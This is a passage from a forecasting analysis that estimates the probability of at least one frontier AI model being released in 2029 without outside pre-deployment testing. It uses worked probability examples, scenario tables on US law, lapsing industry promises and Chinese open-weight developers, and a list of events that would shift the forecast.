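With *q* = 0.1, this gives 65% for ten releases and 96% for thirty. Thirty releases a year is realistic under a broad definition of frontier. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, says that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI deploy frontier updates every few weeks. If each did so every six weeks, the three would make about 26 releases a year.

The formula wrongly treats releases by the same developer as independent. A company with a testing contract, a liaison and a public promise will probably have outsiders test its next model too, while a company with none of these may release all of its models that year without outside testing.

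Take a developer that plans ten releases. There is an 80% chance that it means to have everything tested, in which case 2% of releases slip through. There is a 20% chance that it has decided to leave out its cheaper models, in which case 42% go untested. The average chance per release is still 10%, because 0.8 × 0.02 + 0.2 × 0.42 = 0.10. But the chance of at least one untested release is now only about 35%, compared with 65% if the releases were independent:

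0.8 × (1 − 0.98¹⁰) + 0.2 × (1 − 0.58¹⁰) ≈ 0.35

It is easier to estimate one chance per developer for the whole year. If developer *j* has a chance *rⱼ* of making at least one untested frontier release in 2029, and developers act independently, then:

P = 1 − (1 − *r*₁)(1 − *r*₂)…(1 − *rₖ*)

Developers don't act fully independently either, since a price war or a new law would affect many of them at once. But assuming they do is a smaller error, and the adjustments below partly correct it.

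### A worked example

This example uses assumed inputs to show the method, and there is no evidence that Metaculus forecasters reasoned this way. It defines "frontier" in two ways, narrowly as only models very close to the best and broadly as models up to a year behind. It is lenient on the other judgements, such as counting a test of an ordinary model as covering its Pro version.

Under the narrow reading, six developers matter. Five of them, with established outside testing, each have a 3% chance of an untested release in 2029. The sixth, with a record like xAI's, has a 15% chance:

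1 − 0.97⁵ × 0.85 ≈ 27%

The broad reading adds two Chinese developers of open-weight models at 50% each:

1 − 0.97⁵ × 0.85 × 0.5² ≈ 82%

Weighting the broad reading at 60% and the narrow one at 40% gives an estimate of 0.6 × 82% + 0.4 × 27%, or about 60%.

The 3% figure is easiest to defend for OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* lists pre-deployment evaluations with CAISI among the existing building blocks. Wiblin's *Landmark new METR report* describes how Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta worked with METR on how they use unreleased models internally. But Google and Meta both released flagships in 2025 with no known outside test beforehand, so 3% looks low for those two.

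The 50% estimate for each Chinese developer, rounded from 51%, is the product of two guesses: a 60% chance that the company still has a model within a year of the best in 2029, and an 85% chance that, if it does, it releases at least one such model without an outside test. The second guess is high because DeepSeek, Z.ai and Moonshot each made such a release in 2026.

Other assumptions would give quite different results:

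| Change to the example | Narrow | Broad | Weighted 60/40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27% | 82% | 60% |
| Two of the five careful developers have a 15% chance | 44% | 86% | 69% |
| OpenAI has a 50% chance, because Pro versions count separately | 62% | 91% | 79% |
| The two Chinese developers always do the same thing | 27% | 64% | 49% |
| There are four independent Chinese developers instead of two | 27% | 95% | 68% |

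Chinese developers will probably act somewhat alike, since they share a chip supply and a regulator. But at least four of them released flagship open-weight models in 2026, so two is a low count. These errors work in opposite directions and may roughly cancel.

The choice of reading affects the estimate more than most of the inputs do. Moving ten percentage points of weight from the narrow reading to the broad one raises the estimate by about 5.5 points. To reach Metaculus's 75% without changing anything else, a forecaster would have to put 88% of the weight on the broad reading.

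### New laws and lapsing promises

A new American law would lower the estimate only if it required outside tests, took effect in time and covered the developers most likely to skip them. Metaculus gives a 34% chance of federal safety checks, but the chance of required outside tests is probably lower, because developers could run some of those checks themselves. A reasonable guess is a 15% chance that the United States will require outside tests for most of 2029.

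The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) reviews a proposed framework that would require a CAISI evaluation before release. CAISI couldn't block a model, and if it didn't finish by a deadline, the developer could launch anyway. The institute concludes that the rule would bind only as far as CAISI had the staff and tools to keep up. If CAISI fell behind, some models would be released with an unfinished test, which counts under the lenient reading but not the strict one.

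If such a law cut the American developers' chances by two-thirds, to 1% and 5%, the estimate would fall from 60% to 50%. The drop is modest because most of the remaining probability comes from the two Chinese developers, whose model weights people can download from anywhere.

Promises could also lapse before 2029, and outside evaluators' access could shrink even if no one deliberately breaks a promise. Open Philanthropy, which funds work on AI risk, warns that these evaluators already face significant limits on access and that growing security requirements will make access harder.

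Suppose there is a 25% chance that outside testing has weakened across the industry by 2029. If it has, each of the five careful developers has a 10% chance of releasing a model without outside testing that year, and the sixth has a 30% chance. There is a 60% chance that neither change happens.

| Situation in 2029 | Assumed chance | Narrow | Broad | Weighted 60/40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As in the example | 60% | 27% | 82% | 60% |
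| US law makes outside tests compulsory | 15% | 10% | 77% | 50% |
| Promises have lapsed | 25% | 59% | 90% | 77% |
| Average of the three | | 32% | 83% | 63% |

The possibility that promises will lapse raises the estimate more than the possibility that a law will pass lowers it. This is partly because a lapse seems more likely, and partly because the American developers' chances of an untested release start low, so they can rise further than they can fall.

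### Tests that nobody can prove or disprove

Metaculus could miss an untested release or mistake a secretly tested model for an untested one. The forecast excludes ambiguous and annulled outcomes.

Here are some invented error rates. If an untested release does happen, Metaculus resolves Yes 80% of the time, No 10% of the time and neither 10% of the time. If outsiders tested every frontier release, it still resolves Yes 10% of the time because a system card was silent, No 85% of the time and neither 5% of the time. Starting from 63%, the chance of Yes given a Yes or No is:

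(0.63 × 0.80 + 0.37 × 0.10) / (0.63 × 0.90 + 0.37 × 0.95) ≈ 59%

The errors lower the estimate by only four points, partly because errors in opposite directions offset each other. They would matter more if Metaculus required proof that no test took place. If the question had a 60% chance of resolving Yes and a 30% chance of resolving No after an untested release, and never falsely resolved Yes, the estimate would fall to about 41%.

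Laplace's rule of succession gives a much cruder but useful check on the analysis above. If an event has happened in *s* of *n* past years, the rule estimates its chance as (*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2). Here *n* is 2. Under the broad reading, both 2025 and 2026 had an untested release, so the estimate is 3/4. Under the narrow reading, only 2025 did, because of Gemini 2.5 Pro, so the estimate is 2/4. Weighting the broad reading at 60% and the narrow reading at 40% gives 65%. Two years are a tiny sample, and the rule does not account for anything developers have promised since.

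The adjusted example gives 59%, the past two years give 65%, and the Metaculus crowd gave 75% in June. About 65% is a sensible estimate. It is closer to the example's figure than to the crowd's because the crowd's is old, but it is higher than the example's because of what the forecasters know about the criteria and because the example gives Google and Meta low chances.

The 65% estimate averages two quite different answers, so anyone who can read the criteria should adjust it. The estimate should be about 35% if only models very close to the best count as frontier, and about 80% if models up to a year behind also count.

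### Events that should move the estimate

Announcements of rules deserve less weight than final texts. In May 2026, news broke that the White House was studying a system to vet new models before release. One Manifold trader, apparently a bot, raised its estimate of the chance of a federal AI safety requirement that year from 12% to 45%. The order that President Trump signed in June was voluntary, and Metaculus lists the watered-down text as a reason for lower odds. Discussion of stronger rules continues, and the legal scholars Rozenshtein and Frazier have debated whether FDA-style licensing is inevitable for frontier AI. Stronger rules would affect the outcome only if they applied in 2029.

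The effects below are in percentage points, measured from a starting estimate of 65%. Most come from changing the inputs in the worked example, and the rest are judgement. The effects overlap, so their sum is not their combined effect.

| Event | Direction | Rough size |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus clarifies that only models very close to the best count | Down | 30 |
| Metaculus clarifies that models up to a year behind count | Up | 15 |
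| China requires outside tests for cyberattack or biological weapons before release, and confirms them | Down | 20 |
| The best Chinese models fall well over a year behind | Down | 20 |
| Chinese open-weight models draw level with the best closed ones, and their developers still skip outside tests | Up | 15 to 20 |
| A US law requiring an outside test of each frontier model takes effect before 2029 | Down | 10, or 20 if it also deters Chinese developers from untested releases |
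| OpenAI, Anthropic or Google launches a flagship in 2027 or 2028 with no outside test | Up | 5 to 10 |
| xAI has named, independent groups test two flagships in a row before launch | Down | 5 |
| The European Commission penalises a company that skipped an outside test | Down | 5 |
| New security rules shut outside evaluators out of several companies | Up | 5 |
| Google, Meta and xAI hire experienced capability testers by December 31, 2026 | Down | 1 or 2 |

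The estimate depends most on the criteria for judging a release and on China. American policy and company promises matter less, despite getting most of the news coverage, because they mainly affect developers that already have most of their flagships tested. For a forecaster with little time, the most useful things to follow are how far the best Chinese models are behind the frontier and whether anyone outside the developer tests them before release.

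Once 2029 begins, each month without an untested release should lower the estimate. In the unadjusted example, if outsiders have tested every release from all eight developers by July 1, the chance of an untested release in the rest of the year is 57% under the broad reading and 15% under the narrow one. The weighted estimate falls from 60% in January to 40%. It should arguably be lower still, because six months of consistent testing suggest that the developers have a firm policy of it.

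If a Chinese developer released an untested model early in 2029, the main uncertainty would be how to read the criteria. If the model were within a year of the best but not very close to it, the answer would be Yes at once under the broad reading, while the chance for the whole year would still be 27% under the narrow reading. With a 60% weight on the broad reading, the forecast would be 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.27, or about 71%. If Metaculus then left the question open for months after the release became widely known, the narrow reading would seem more likely, and the forecast should fall towards 27%.
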